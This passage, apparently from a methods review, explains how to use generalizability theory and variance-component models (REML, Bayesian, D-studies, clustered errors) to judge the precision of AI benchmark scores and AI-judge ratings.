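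Some conclusions depend entirely on an interaction. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) tests whether a model's ordering of possible outcomes stays the same when researchers use a different instrument to elicit its preferences. Its main measure is the model × instrument × outcome component divided by the sum of that component and the model × outcome component. A value near 1 means that the result describes a pairing of model and instrument and gives little information about the model alone. Without repeated measurements, noise would inflate the three-way component and make preferences look more dependent on the instrument than they are.

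Software can hide the problem. According to AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.metrics.generalizability* (2026), the Python library torch_measure assigns all the remaining variation to the interaction when there are no repeats and returns a residual of zero. A separate flag indicates that the data can't identify the residual, but a user who missed it might conclude that the measurements had no noise.

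### Restricted maximum likelihood

Analysis of variance is easy to check by hand, but its formulas assume a complete table. Most researchers now fit a mixed model, which can contain both fixed and random effects, and estimate the components with software. Maximum likelihood estimates are the values that make the observed scores most probable, usually assuming that the random effects are normally distributed.

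Ordinary maximum likelihood underestimates variance components when there are few levels, because it treats estimated averages as exact. For four independent numbers, such as 64, 56, 62 and 58, it divides the sum of squared deviations by four and gives a variance of 10. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) divides by three to account for having estimated the average, and gives 13.3. With a complete, balanced table and no negative estimates, REML and analysis of variance give the same components. Kishore found that they agreed to three decimal places.

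The usual software is lme4, a package for the statistical language R. For the worked example, the command is:

```
lmer(score ~ 1 + (1 | method) + (1 | corpus), data = scores)
```

The first 1 stands for the overall average, and each bracket requests a variance component. The software reports the remainder as the residual. With prompts added, the command becomes:

```
lmer(score ~ 1 + (1 | method) + (1 | corpus) + (1 | prompt) +
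     (1 | method:corpus) + (1 | method:prompt) + (1 | corpus:prompt),
     data = scores)
```

A researcher with repeats can add `(1 | method:corpus:prompt)`. Fixed facets go in as ordinary terms without brackets, and Messing enters temperature and the choice of judge this way.

REML is a sensible default for numerical scores when the table is nearly complete and the facets have a reasonable number of levels. There are also packages written for AI evaluation, but users should check what their functions assume. For example, aiEvalR's *The Generalizability-Theory Core* demonstrates an R function on 240 simulated scores from 20 tasks, three prompts, two models and two runs. The demonstration treats the tasks as the object of measurement and the models as a source of error, whereas someone comparing models needs the reverse. It also gives run 1 an effect shared by every task and model, as if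 a reused run number, like a reused seed number, were a shared condition.

### Bayesian mixed models

A Bayesian analysis fits the same kind of equation but starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which component values are plausible before the researcher sees the data. Updating the prior with the data gives a posterior distribution, from which the software draws several thousand sets of components. Calculating the generalizability coefficient for each set gives a best estimate and a range for the coefficient.

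Hardy and colleagues chose this approach for a leaderboard covering 54 models, 13 scaffolds, 1,117 tasks and nine benchmarks. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. Most combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark were missing, and each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The researchers used the R package brms, with priors that favoured small or moderate standard deviations but allowed large ones. The full model took about 5.5 hours to run on a laptop, and a model of one benchmark took about 6.5 minutes.

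The extra time is worthwhile when a facet has few levels, many cells are empty, or the researcher needs an interval for a ratio of components. However, the prior has more influence when there are few levels. A prior for standard deviations with a scale of 2.5 is wide for the log-odds that Hardy and colleagues analysed, but narrow for percentages, where corpora might easily differ by 10 points. Researchers should therefore refit the model with another reasonable prior. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) reports a different check, a REML fit of the same formula, which gave similar estimates and the same ordering of components.

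### Negative estimates and zeros

Estimating a variance by subtraction can give a negative number, even though the true variance can't be negative. If the corpus mean square in the worked example had been 2.5 instead of 40, the estimated corpus component would have been (2.5 − 4)/3 = −0.5. Negative estimates often arise by chance. For a normally distributed table with three methods and four corpora, the estimate is negative about 55% of the time when corpora make no difference, and about 14% of the time when the true corpus component is as large as the remainder.

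The usual remedy is to replace a negative estimate with zero. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) does this in its 15-component study of automated essay marking, citing Brennan and Cronbach. The usual REML software doesn't allow negative components, so it returns exactly zero and warns of a "singular fit". Messing advises researchers to report these zeros openly, and notes that a Bayesian model with a suitable prior avoids them.

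A small study can easily produce an estimate of zero for a facet that matters, as the 14% figure shows. A zero is therefore not evidence that the facet is harmless, whichever of these remedies is used. Replacing negative estimates with zero while keeping the positive ones also makes the estimated component slightly too large on average.

A large negative estimate may mean that the model doesn't suit the data. For example, if the researcher recorded each method's rank within a corpus instead of its success rate, every corpus would have the same average rank, 2. The corpus mean square would then be zero even if the corpora differed greatly in difficulty, and the estimated component would be negative whenever the order of the methods varied between corpora.

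Significance tests need an adjustment too. A variance can't be negative, but a standard likelihood-ratio test assumes that the true value could lie on either side of the value being tested. For a single component, this makes the usual p-value about twice as large as it should be, so 0.08 should be 0.04. Stanford AIMS Lab argues that it is often more useful to check whether including the component changes the conclusion. A statistically significant interaction may not be worth adding to the model if it leaves the reliability and the ranking almost unchanged.

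### Missing cells

If the score for A on corpus 2 were missing, A's average would rise from 54 to 56 only because corpus 2 is the hardest. The corpus effects would no longer cancel, and the simple formulas would mix them into the method component. The torch_measure function stops with an error if any score is missing. REML and Bayesian models can use the remaining scores because they estimate the method and corpus effects together. When Kishore deleted 3% of the simulated ratings at random, no component changed by more than 0.001.

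Real tables are often smaller, and missing scores affect the estimates more. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested models with several scaffolds on several safety benchmarks, but had no valid results for one model on a benchmark of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The generalizability coefficient was 0.25 without that model, 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, and 0.37 when both were kept and the coefficient was estimated with REML. All three 95% intervals ran from 0 to nearly 0.9, which is too wide to tell which estimate is most accurate.

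Mixed models can handle missing scores if they were lost by accident or for reasons evident from the other scores, but they can't correct for developers withholding their worst results. Hardy and colleagues note that their own method doesn't remove this selection either.

The remaining cells must also connect the levels to one another. If one group of methods were tested only on news corpora and another only on novels, no method would be tested on both, and a difference between the groups could come from the methods or the texts. In the leaderboard that Hardy and colleagues studied, eight of the nine benchmarks shared a scaffold, and a second scaffold linked the ninth benchmark to one of the eight. They point out that a Bayesian model will produce estimates even without such links, but that those estimates will come from the prior.

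### Yes/no outcomes

Many scores begin as yes/no results, such as whether a model answered correctly. In a linear model, these are coded as 1 and 0, and the variance components are on the probability scale. In a logistic model, the components are on the log-odds scale, where log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. On that scale, the residual variance is fixed by convention at π²/3, or about 3.29, rather than estimated from the data.

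The probability and log-odds scales can give very different shares of variance, especially when success rates are close to 0 or 100%. Suppose that changing the corpus raises one lens's success rate from 50% to 60% and another's from 98% to 99%. The first change is ten times as large in probability, but the second is larger in log-odds (0.70 compared with 0.41). In Messing's comparisons of pairs of political texts, differences between items within a category made up 17% of the variance in the linear model and 33% in the logistic one, while the item × judge interaction made up about 38% in both. In a safety benchmark where 94% of the verdicts were "safe", that interaction made up 44% of the variance in the linear model and 87% in the logistic one.

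Messing uses the linear model for the main results, because its components lead directly to the standard error of a percentage, and recommends a logistic check when the success rate falls outside roughly 30–70%. Hardy and colleagues prefer the logistic model, because linear approximations can mislead when models solve nearly all the tasks or almost none. The choice should depend on the claim. Estimating how far a reported pass rate might move requires components on the probability scale, while the logistic scale is usually better for comparing models' underlying ability across easy and hard tasks. Shares of variation from the two scales shouldn't be compared with each other.

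### How poorly a few levels pin down a component

Even with thousands of scores, a researcher can know little about a facet that has only three levels. The table below shows the 95% interval for a simple between-corpus mean square, as a multiple of the estimate. The intervals are calculated assuming that corpus averages follow a normal distribution, so these multiples depend only on the number of corpora.

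| Number of corpora | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 | 39.5 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 2.1 |

The upper limits are so high because three corpora can easily resemble one another by chance, even when corpora in general vary widely. In the worked example, the corpus mean square of 40 has an interval from about 13 to 556. Subtracting the remainder and dividing by three gives an estimate of 12 for the corpus component, with a rough interval from 3 to 184. The standard deviation between corpora could therefore be anywhere from under 2 to nearly 14 points. The generalizability coefficient of 0.90 is also uncertain because there are only three methods, and its 95% interval runs from 0.50 to almost 1.

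A variance component estimated from only a few levels remains imprecise even with many scores per level. Kishore's simulation had 7,200 ratings but only three models, and the component for differences in the models' severity was 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The run-to-run component, which drew on thousands of repeats, had an interval from 0.104 to 0.112.

The leaderboard analysis by Hardy and colleagues shows the same pattern in real data. The estimated standard deviations were almost identical, at 0.78 log-odds for models and 0.79 for scaffolds. The interval ran from 0.52 to 1.07 for the 54 models, but from 0.06 to 1.74 for the 13 scaffolds. Given the data, it was about equally likely that models varied more than scaffolds or less, so the similar estimates do not establish that the two varied equally.

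Across 1,000 simulated studies, Messing's estimates of the prompt component were on average only 4–5% too high with two prompt wordings, and the bias was smaller with three or more. But a researcher normally has only one study, and a single estimate can be far off even when the method is nearly right on average.

Some published intervals are also too narrow. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data and recalculating the result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* describes resampling five models while keeping the same scaffolds and benchmarks, and torch_measure likewise resamples only the objects of measurement. These intervals leave out the uncertainty from having few levels of the other facets.

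When new levels of a facet are easy to add, it is best to add more, and Kishore suggests six to ten checked paraphrases for a prompt facet. When levels are scarce, as with capable models, Kishore recommends reporting the interval, considering a Bayesian analysis, or treating the facet as fixed and narrowing the claim. Hardy and colleagues instead analysed all nine benchmarks together, so that scaffolds from different benchmarks contributed to one estimate. This increases precision but assumes that scaffolds vary to a similar extent across the benchmarks.

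## Choosing how many prompts, corpora and seeds to use, and reporting the uncertainty

Variance components describe single scores, such as the result of one lens fitted on one corpus and applied to one prompt. Researchers usually publish averages over many scores, so they need to know how much error remains after averaging. A decision study (D-study) calculates this from the components, including for designs that nobody has run.

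The basic rule is to divide each component by the number of levels averaged over. Brennan, in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, applies it to a school science test in which three raters marked each pupil on five practical tasks. The pupils × tasks component was by far the largest source of error, and the raters hardly differed. Five tasks and three raters gave a generalizability coefficient of 0.73. Ten tasks and one rater would give 0.82, with 10 marks per pupil instead of 15.

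### Three designs for one study

Suppose researchers compare several kinds of lens by a score from 0 to 100. They fit each kind on *n* corpora and score every fitted lens on the same *k* prompts. The error variance of one method's average score is

[σ²(*C*) + σ²(*MC*)]/*n* + [σ²(*P*) + σ²(*MP*)]/*k* + [σ²(*CP*) + σ²(*R*)]/*nk*.

The last two components are divided by *nk* because each combination of corpus and prompt contributes its own error. With the invented components in the table below, one corpus and 200 prompts give (16 + 12)/1 + (100 + 60)/200 + (20 + 120)/200 = 29.5. The standard error is the square root of this, 5.4 points.

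| | Single score | 1 corpus, 200 prompts | 5 corpora, 40 prompts | 5 corpora, 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Corpus | 16 | 16 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Method × corpus | 12 | 12 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Prompt | 100 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Method × prompt | 60 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Corpus × prompt | 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Remainder | 120 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| **Error variance, level of a score** | | 29.5 | 10.3 | 6.54 |
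| **Error variance, ranking** | | 12.9 | 4.5 | 2.82 |
| **Standard error of a score** | | 5.4 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| **Generalizability** | | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| **Dependability** | | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

For one corpus, the error that affects rankings is 12 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 12.9, so the generalizability coefficient is 36/(36 + 12.9) = 0.74. With all the error included, the dependability coefficient is 36/(36 + 29.5) = 0.55.

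One corpus with 200 prompts and five corpora with 40 prompts each both produce 200 scores per method, but using five corpora cuts the standard error from 5.4 to 3.2. As with a single judge, adding prompts can't remove the error that comes from using a single corpus. With one corpus, even unlimited prompts would leave an error variance of 28, a standard error of 5.3 and a generalizability coefficient of at most 36/(36 + 12) = 0.75.

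A researcher with only one corpus would probably calculate a naive standard error from the spread of the 200 prompt scores. The variance of those scores is 100 + 60 + 20 + 120 = 300, which gives √(300/200) ≈ 1.2. This is suitable for a claim about one fitted lens, but for a claim about the method it is less than a quarter of the true standard error. A 95% interval based on it would contain the method's true average only about 34% of the time.

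### The cost of a new fit

Five corpora require five fits per method, which may take far more compute than the scoring. If one fit takes as much compute as scoring *f* prompts, each method takes as much as scoring *n*(*f* + *k*) prompts.

| Design | Cost if *f* = 100 | Cost if *f* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 corpus, 200 prompts | 300 | 1,200 |
| 5 corpora, 40 prompts | 700 | 5,200 |
| 5 corpora, 200 prompts | 1,500 | 6,000 |

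When each fit takes a lot of compute, there is little reason to limit the number of prompts. With *f* = 1,000, increasing the prompts per corpus from 40 to 200 raises the total compute for five corpora by 15%, to 6,000, and lowers the standard error from 3.2 to 2.6. Using the same total for four corpora with 500 prompts each would give a standard error of 2.7. When fits take little compute, more corpora are worth including. With *f* = 100, a total of 1,500 would allow eight corpora with 87 prompts each and give a standard error of 2.4.

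The compute needed to add corpora depends on the tool. With a lens, a researcher can store the model's activations for each prompt and apply all five fitted matrices to them, so extra corpora add few runs of the model. Each new corpus requires training another sparse autoencoder if that is the tool being used.

Each fit may also have its own seed. Suppose repeated fits on one corpus showed that 8 of the 12 units of method × corpus variance came from the seed. Averaging three seeds on one corpus, with 200 prompts, would reduce the standard error from 5.4 to 4.9. Using three corpora with one new seed each would take the same number of fits but reduce it to 3.2, because it would average over both seeds and corpora. Running several seeds on one corpus is still useful for estimating how much the seed matters.

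Repeated runs of a model on the same question are often a poor use of money too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Asking every question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times reduces it by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the questions still differ. Doubling the number of questions would halve the variance for the same price as asking each one twice. Repeats are more useful when no more questions are available.

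### Comparing two methods on the same prompts and corpora

Suppose methods A and B are fitted on the same corpora and scored on the same prompts. Subtracting B's average from A's gives

(*M*A − *M*B) + average of (*MC*A − *MC*B) + average of (*MP*A − *MP*B) + average of (*R*A − *R*B).

The terms *C*, *P* and *CP* cancel because they are identical in both averages. A difficult corpus or an easy set of prompts moves both scores by the same amount. Only the remainder and the interactions with method are left.

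Each remaining error term appears once for A and once for B, so the variance of the difference is twice the error variance for rankings:

- 1 corpus, 200 prompts: √(2 × 12.9) = 5.1
- 5 corpora, 40 prompts: √(2 × 4.5) = 3.0
- 5 corpora, 200 prompts: √(2 × 2.82) = 2.4

If the methods had used different corpora and prompts, no error would cancel in the difference between their scores, so the standard errors would be √2 times those of a single score, or 7.7, 4.5 and 3.6.

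Miller recommends the same approach for two models that answer the same questions: subtract the scores question by question and calculate the standard error of the differences. An equivalent formula uses the two separate standard errors and the correlation *r* between the models' scores:

SE(A − B)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2*r* × SE(A) × SE(B).

If two models' scores have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be if the scores were uncorrelated. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that the paired test is the two-model case of repeated-measures analysis of variance, which can compare any number of models at once.

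Pairing by prompt does not account for the choice of corpus. With one corpus, a question-by-question analysis of the lenses would give a standard error of √[2 × (60 + 120)/200] = 1.3, but the correct standard error for new corpora is 5.1. If A and B were equally good on average over all corpora, this test would still find a significant difference about 60% of the time. In those cases, one fitted lens would often be better than the other, but its method would not be better on average.

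Anand multiplies the standard error by 1.96 to get a minimum detectable difference, which is about 10, 5.9 and 4.7 points for the three designs above. A researcher who hopes to detect a five-point improvement can therefore rule out the first two designs before fitting anything. But the minimum detectable difference is only a threshold for statistical significance. A true difference of exactly that size would be significant only about half the time, so a study needs a smaller standard error to have a good chance of detecting it.

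Comparing many methods also makes false positives more likely. Six methods make 15 pairs, and when two methods are equally good, a test at the 5% level will still be significant about one time in 20. The Python library *evalci* (2026) tests every pair and adjusts the p-values for the number of tests, so that researchers can't correct only for the comparisons they chose to report.

### Intervals when there are few levels

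The multiplier of 1.96 assumes that the researcher knows the standard error exactly. If most of the error comes from the choice of corpora and the study has only five, the standard error is a rough estimate. In Messing's simulations with 30 items, three prompt wordings and three judges, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 89–91% of the time.

A *t*-based interval allows for this by using a larger multiplier. The multiplier is 12.7 for two levels, 4.3 for three, 2.8 for five and 2.3 for ten. With five corpora and 200 prompts, the 95% interval for a lens's score widens from ±5.0 to ±7.1 points. This interval is slightly too wide, because part of the error comes from the prompts, and 200 prompts are enough to estimate that part well. Satterthwaite's approximation, which combines the degrees of freedom from each source, gives ±6.5.

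A common shortcut is to average the scores for each corpus and treat the five averages as independent results. This underestimates the standard error because all five averages come from the same prompts, so an unusually easy set of prompts raises them together without adding to the spread between them. The shortcut would typically give a standard error of 2.5 instead of 3.2 with 40 prompts, and 2.4 instead of 2.6 with 200.

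The parametric bootstrap is useful for quantities that have no simple formula, such as the dependability coefficient. The software draws new corpus effects from a normal distribution with a variance of 16, new prompt effects from one with a variance of 100, and so on. It adds these to make a simulated set of scores, then refits the model. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval.

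Anand used this method to compare how precisely a study can estimate different quantities. The interval for the minimum detectable difference extended only about 7% on either side of the estimate, while the interval for the variance between AI systems was wider than the estimate. The minimum detectable difference depends on error components estimated from thousands of scores. A reliability coefficient also depends on the variance between systems, which was estimated from only 42 systems. Anand therefore treats the detectable difference as the main result and gives the coefficient as a range.

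An important weakness of the parametric bootstrap is that it treats the fitted model as true. If five corpora happen to resemble one another, the simulated corpora will too, and the interval may be much too narrow. A researcher can test for this by repeating the simulation with a larger corpus component, taken from the upper part of that component's own interval.

The ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the observed data, can give badly biased variance estimates when a facet has few levels. Tong and Brennan (2004), in *Bootstrap Procedures for Estimating Standard Errors of Estimated Variance Components*, simulated tests with 100 people, 20 items and two occasions. When they resampled all three, a variance component with a true value of 144 was estimated at 67. Most of the underestimate came from resampling occasions, because half of the resamples drew the same occasion twice and so contained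 no variation between occasions. They propose corrections for this bias and recommend resampling only the facet concerned or, for an interaction, the facet with the most levels. Even then, results in the nested design improved when they increased the number of occasions from two to four and six.

### Keeping related prompts together

Resampling works better for prompts, which are usually numerous, but only if the researcher keeps related prompts together. Suppose the 200 prompts are really 50 questions, each with four rewordings. A lens that fails on one wording will probably fail on the others, so the 200 scores are not independent. If scores for rewordings of the same question have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the average is 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4 times as large as the naive formula implies. The 200 prompts then provide about as much information as 59 independent ones, and the naive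 standard error of 1.2 should be 2.3, before any allowance for corpora.

Researchers can correct for this without knowing the correlation by using a clustered standard error. They subtract the overall average from each score and add up the resulting deviations for each question. They then square the 50 totals, sum the squares, take the square root and divide by 200. If a question's rewordings all score high or all score low, their deviations add up to a large total, which increases the standard error. Unrelated deviations tend to cancel. To compare two methods, researchers apply the same calculation to the differences in score.

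Miller found that this made a large difference on some real benchmarks. DROP asks several questions about each passage of text, and clustering by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which translates each maths problem into several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. RACE-H, another reading test, also has questions that share a passage, but its standard error rose only from 0.46 to 0.51 points.

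A cluster bootstrap does the same job by resampling whole questions. Each resample draws 50 questions with replacement and keeps every rewording of each question, along with every method's scores on every corpus. Keeping the methods together ensures that the difficulty they share still cancels when they are compared. Repeated answers to one question also need to stay together, because treating them as independent understates the error, as *evalci* warns.

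Resampling works reasonably well with fifty questions but not with five corpora. There are only 126 different ways to draw five corpora with replacement, and the variance of the resampled averages is on average a fifth too small. A sensible compromise is to cluster the prompts by question and use a *t*-based interval or a mixed model for the corpora.

### How large a pilot should be

D-study calculations require estimates of variance components, which usually come from a pilot. Messing recommends a pilot with at least 30 items, three prompt wordings and five repeated runs, at one temperature and with one judge, which takes at least 450 requests to a model. A smaller pilot of 30 items, two wordings and three runs takes 180 requests, but Messing offers it only as a guide to which component is largest.

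These recommendations are based mainly on simulations, in which the estimate of the prompt component was slightly less biased with three wordings than with two. Bias fell below 5% for every component only in studies with more than 1,000 observations, over twice the size of the recommended pilot.

Messing also compared a pilot with a full study of political ideology ratings. The pilot used 4,050 requests for each scoring method and cost $16, while the full study used 54,000 and cost $75. The largest variance components ranked in the same order in both. When judges chose between pairs of texts, the variance predicted from the pilot was within 5.8% of the full result. When they gave ratings from 1 to 5, the prediction was 25.5% too low, because the pilot estimated several small components as zero. The pilot was a subset of the full data, so this is a fairly easy test. Messing suggests treating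 predictions from a pilot as accurate to within 20–30%.

A pilot is most trustworthy when one source of error is much larger than the others. In the simulations, the choice between adding wordings and adding runs based on a pilot was correct over 90% of the time in such cases. It was little better than chance when the two were almost equally useful, but the choice matters less then. Estimates of the error components also transfer poorly between models. Predictions of a cheaper model's error from the components of a simulated frontier model were off by 55–59%, and predictions in the other direction were off by 127–154%, although the recommended improvement was usually still right. The pilot should therefore use the same model as the main study.

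For corpora, the simplest guide is the standard error of the component itself. Tong and Brennan give the formula

SE = (1/*q*) × √(sum of 2 × MS²/df),

where the sum covers every mean square used to estimate the component, df is its degrees of freedom, and *q* is the number of scores behind each level. With six kinds of lens, five corpora and 200 prompts, *q* is 6 × 200 = 1,200 for corpora, and the corpus component of 16 has a standard error of 12.9. Using 1,000 prompts would barely change this, at 12.8, but using ten corpora would reduce it to 8.6. A pilot for a lens study could reasonably have five or more corpora and a few dozen prompts, which is nearly the opposite of how most people would design one. Kishore's advice to use six to ten wordings follows the same logic.

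The number of repeated runs needed depends on how much the things being measured differ from one another. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) studies how consistently language models recommend brands, and the work is linked to a company that sells such audits. It sets the number of runs at four times the ratio of run-to-run variance to between-question variance. Averaging over that many runs reduces the error variance to a quarter of the between-question variance, which gives a reliability of 0.8. Across 250 different questions, one or two runs were enough. Across five versions of one question about gifts, the reliability after five runs was only 0.27, with an interval from 0 to 0.52. That estimate implies about 54 runs, but the interval is too wide to settle on any number. An earlier version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of runs, which Żatuchin withdrew after finding that they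 came from synthetic data.

Researchers should also check that repeated runs generate new answers. Anand initially found that 99.8% of repeated requests to AI judges returned a stored copy of the first answer, which would have made the judges appear perfectly consistent.

### What to put in the results table

Published papers often leave out the information needed to judge a score's precision. Anand audited papers that used AI judges to compare systems and found that 70% gave the number of test items, 46% reported any uncertainty, and 20% said whether the evaluation had been repeated. Miller recommends reporting the numbers of questions and clusters, and, for each pair of models, the difference between their scores, its standard error and the correlation between their scores. Messing recommends also reporting the exact prompts, the model version and date, the temperature and how alternative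 wordings were generated. Messing says studies with several facets should also report the variance components and justify their design.

For the lens example, suppose the final study compares six methods on five corpora and 200 separately written prompts. It scores the whole vocabulary in the main analysis and repeats the analysis on a fixed subset of 5,000 tokens. The first part of the table shows how many levels of each source the study sampled and how much that source contributed.

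| Source | Levels | Role | Variance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | 6 | Object of measurement | 36 (12 to 231) |
| Corpus | 5 | Random | 16 (4 to 148) |
| Prompt | 200 | Random | 100 (80 to 127) |
| Method × corpus | 30 | Random | 12 (7 to 26) |
| Method × prompt | 1,200 | Random | 60 (53 to 68) |
| Corpus × prompt | 1,000 | Random | 20 (16 to 24) |
| Remainder | 6,000 scores | Error | 120 (115 to 125) |
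| Scored vocabulary | 2 | Fixed | Reported separately |

The intervals come from the mean squares, as in the earlier three-lens example. Each method has one fit per corpus, so the method × corpus component includes any variation between seeds. A study that repeated the fits with different seeds would have a separate row for seeds.

The second part matches each standard error to a claim. Suppose methods A and B average 67 and 61 on the whole vocabulary, and 78 and 74 on the subset.

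| Claim | Vocabulary | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's score, new corpora and prompts | Whole | 67 | 2.6 | 60 to 74 |
| A's score, these five corpora, new prompts | Whole | 67 | 1.0 | 65 to 69 |
| A minus B, new corpora and prompts | Whole | 6 | 2.4 | −0.6 to 12.6 |
| A minus B, these five corpora, new prompts | Whole | 6 | 0.9 | 4.2 to 7.8 |
| A's score, new corpora and prompts | Subset | 78 | 2.4 | 71 to 85 |
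| A minus B, new corpora and prompts | Subset | 4 | 2.5 | −2.9 to 10.9 |

The claims about new corpora use the *t* multiplier for five levels, and the subset's standard errors come from a separate fit of the model. A clearly beats B on these five corpora, but the researcher can't rule out a tie on ordinary English corpora in general. With the usual multiplier of 1.96, the interval for the difference on such corpora would have been 1.3 to 10.7, and the researcher would have concluded that A was better. Ten corpora with the same 200 prompts would narrow the interval to about ±4.0 points, enough to exclude a tie if the six-point difference held up.

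## Benchmark scores and scores given by AI judges

The lens study used invented numbers, but Messing has estimated the same kinds of variance components from real scores on tasks that include safety verdicts, exam questions and ratings of political ideology. The largest source of variance differed from task to task, so a change that makes one score more reliable may do little for another.

### Judges who disagree about particular answers

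The safety study used 36 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark that covers 12 kinds of hazard, such as hate speech and self-harm. Four models responded to each prompt, and Messing dropped three refusals, leaving 141 answers. Three AI judges each labelled every answer safe or unsafe eight times for each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. The 50,760 requests cost about $12.

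The judges labelled 94% of the answers safe and were unanimous about most of them. They disagreed mainly about borderline cases, such as whether a refusal was adequate. This item × judge interaction accounted for 44% of the variance, and repeated runs and other unexplained variation accounted for 28%. The wording of the instructions accounted for less than 5%, so better instructions would have done little to make the result more precise.

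Using one judge instead of three would roughly double the variance of the estimated safety rate, while doubling the number of answers would reduce it by 39%. Messing also compared several designs with the usual one, which has one judge, one wording and one run. Three judges and three wordings would take nine times as many requests and cut the standard error by 49%. Three judges, five wordings and eight runs would take 120 times as many requests as the usual design but cut the standard error by only another 3%.

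The judges ranged from a small model to a frontier one, so their disagreements might have come from differences in ability. To test this, Messing had three groups of judges score the same 24 answers. The interaction accounted for 24% of the variance for the original judges, 28% for three open-weight models and 61% for three frontier models. Stronger judges evidently don't always agree more. The exact shares are less certain, because the original judges' share was 44% on 141 answers but 24% on these 24.

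The analysis also pools the four models' answers, so it estimates how precisely the judges measure an overall safety rate but doesn't test whether they would rank the four models in the same order. As Anand argued, testing this requires a separate component for the interaction between systems and judges.

### Questions with an answer key

Messing put 200 multiple-choice MMLU questions, which need no judge, to three models in 72,000 requests that varied the wording, temperature and run. Differences between questions in the same category made up 43% of the variance, and the question × model interaction, meaning differences in which questions each model got right, made up 21%. Wording accounted for 0.5% through effects common to all questions and another 8% through effects that varied by question.

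A simulation then compared three ways of using the same number of requests. The first asked each question three times in one wording, and the second asked each question once in one wording. The third used the variance components to decide what to add, which meant new questions until none were left and then new wordings. Its typical error was about half that of the other two, which stopped improving once they had used all 200 questions. Its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy at least 98% of the time, compared with 91–93% for the others.

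Adding wordings has an advantage only when the evaluator runs out of questions. The full MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so an evaluator with access to all of them could keep adding questions for much longer. The 98% figure means that the intervals were somewhat wider than necessary.

### Why the largest source changes

The ideology study used 150 items based on models' written responses to political prompts. Judges either rated how conservative a response was from 1 to 5 or chose between two responses. The table compares its shares of variance, in per cent, with those from the other two tasks. In the MMLU column, "judge" means the model taking the test.

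| Source | Safety verdicts | MMLU | Ideology ratings | Ideology pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items within a category | 18 | 43 | 72 | 13 |
| Item × judge | 44 | 21 | 13 | 30 |
| Repeated runs and remainder | 28 | 20 | 9 | 31 |
| Item × wording | 4 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Judge | Under 1 | Under 1 | 2 | 21 |

Items account for most of the variance when they differ widely and the scores reflect those differences. MMLU questions range from easy to hard, and political responses range from liberal to conservative. The safety answers were nearly all acceptable, so disagreement over a few borderline cases could make up a large share of a small total variance. The 44% figure also applies only to the probability scale, and on the log-odds scale it is 87%.

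The choice of judge mattered much more when judges compared pairs of responses than when they gave ratings. One judge chose the first response 5–15% of the time, another 22–34% and the third 55–71%. Position was part of the problem. In the pilot, the judges chose the second response about 81% of the time, and they still did so 66% of the time after Messing balanced the order and adjusted for it. Relying on one judge would increase the variance of the average by 23% for ratings and 101% for pairs. The judges also answered different questions in the two tasks, so the scoring method may not explain the whole difference.

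Two scores taken from the same text can have different main sources of variance. Haase and colleagues asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle and measured the originality and number of ideas. Prompts explained 36% of the variance in originality but only 4% in the number of ideas. Several prompts encouraged originality, but none was designed to change how many ideas a model produced. Repeated runs explained 11% of the variance in originality and 34% in the number of ideas. Part of this difference between the scores is probably due to averaging, because each originality score was the mean of about 48 ideas, whereas each count was a single number.

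The choice of items can also change what a variance component means. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) collected over a million scores from four judges in 27 languages, using nine prompting strategies, such as giving examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning. For translations, language explained 33% of the variation in scores and the judge less than 1%. When they removed the one dataset of machine translations, leaving only human reference translations, language's share fell to 3%, the judge's rose to 5% and that of the judge × strategy interaction reached 11%. The machine translations varied in quality between languages, so much of the original 33% probably reflected real differences in quality.

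Over all tasks, the judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores, the strategy 1.2% and their interaction 5.6%. Writing the instructions in the language of the answer raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points on a five-point scale but lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32, so a study with only one of these judges would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other. The interaction is this large partly because Gemma gave much lower scores than the other judges under the plain baseline instructions, but similar scores under the other strategies.

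### How much prompt wording matters

Earlier research on prompts suggests much larger effects than the safety and MMLU studies do. Messing reports that Sclar and colleagues (2024) found that formatting alone could change accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that the models' rankings depended on the prompt. These studies established that a score from one prompt can mislead. However, 76 points is the widest gap found, whereas a variance component describes a typical difference.

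The wordings were also more alike in the newer study. A Claude model wrote paraphrases of one instruction, all with the same task and answer format. Messing therefore treats the estimated prompt effect as a lower bound. The result is good evidence that small rewordings mattered less than the choice of judge in the safety study, but not that prompts in general have little effect.

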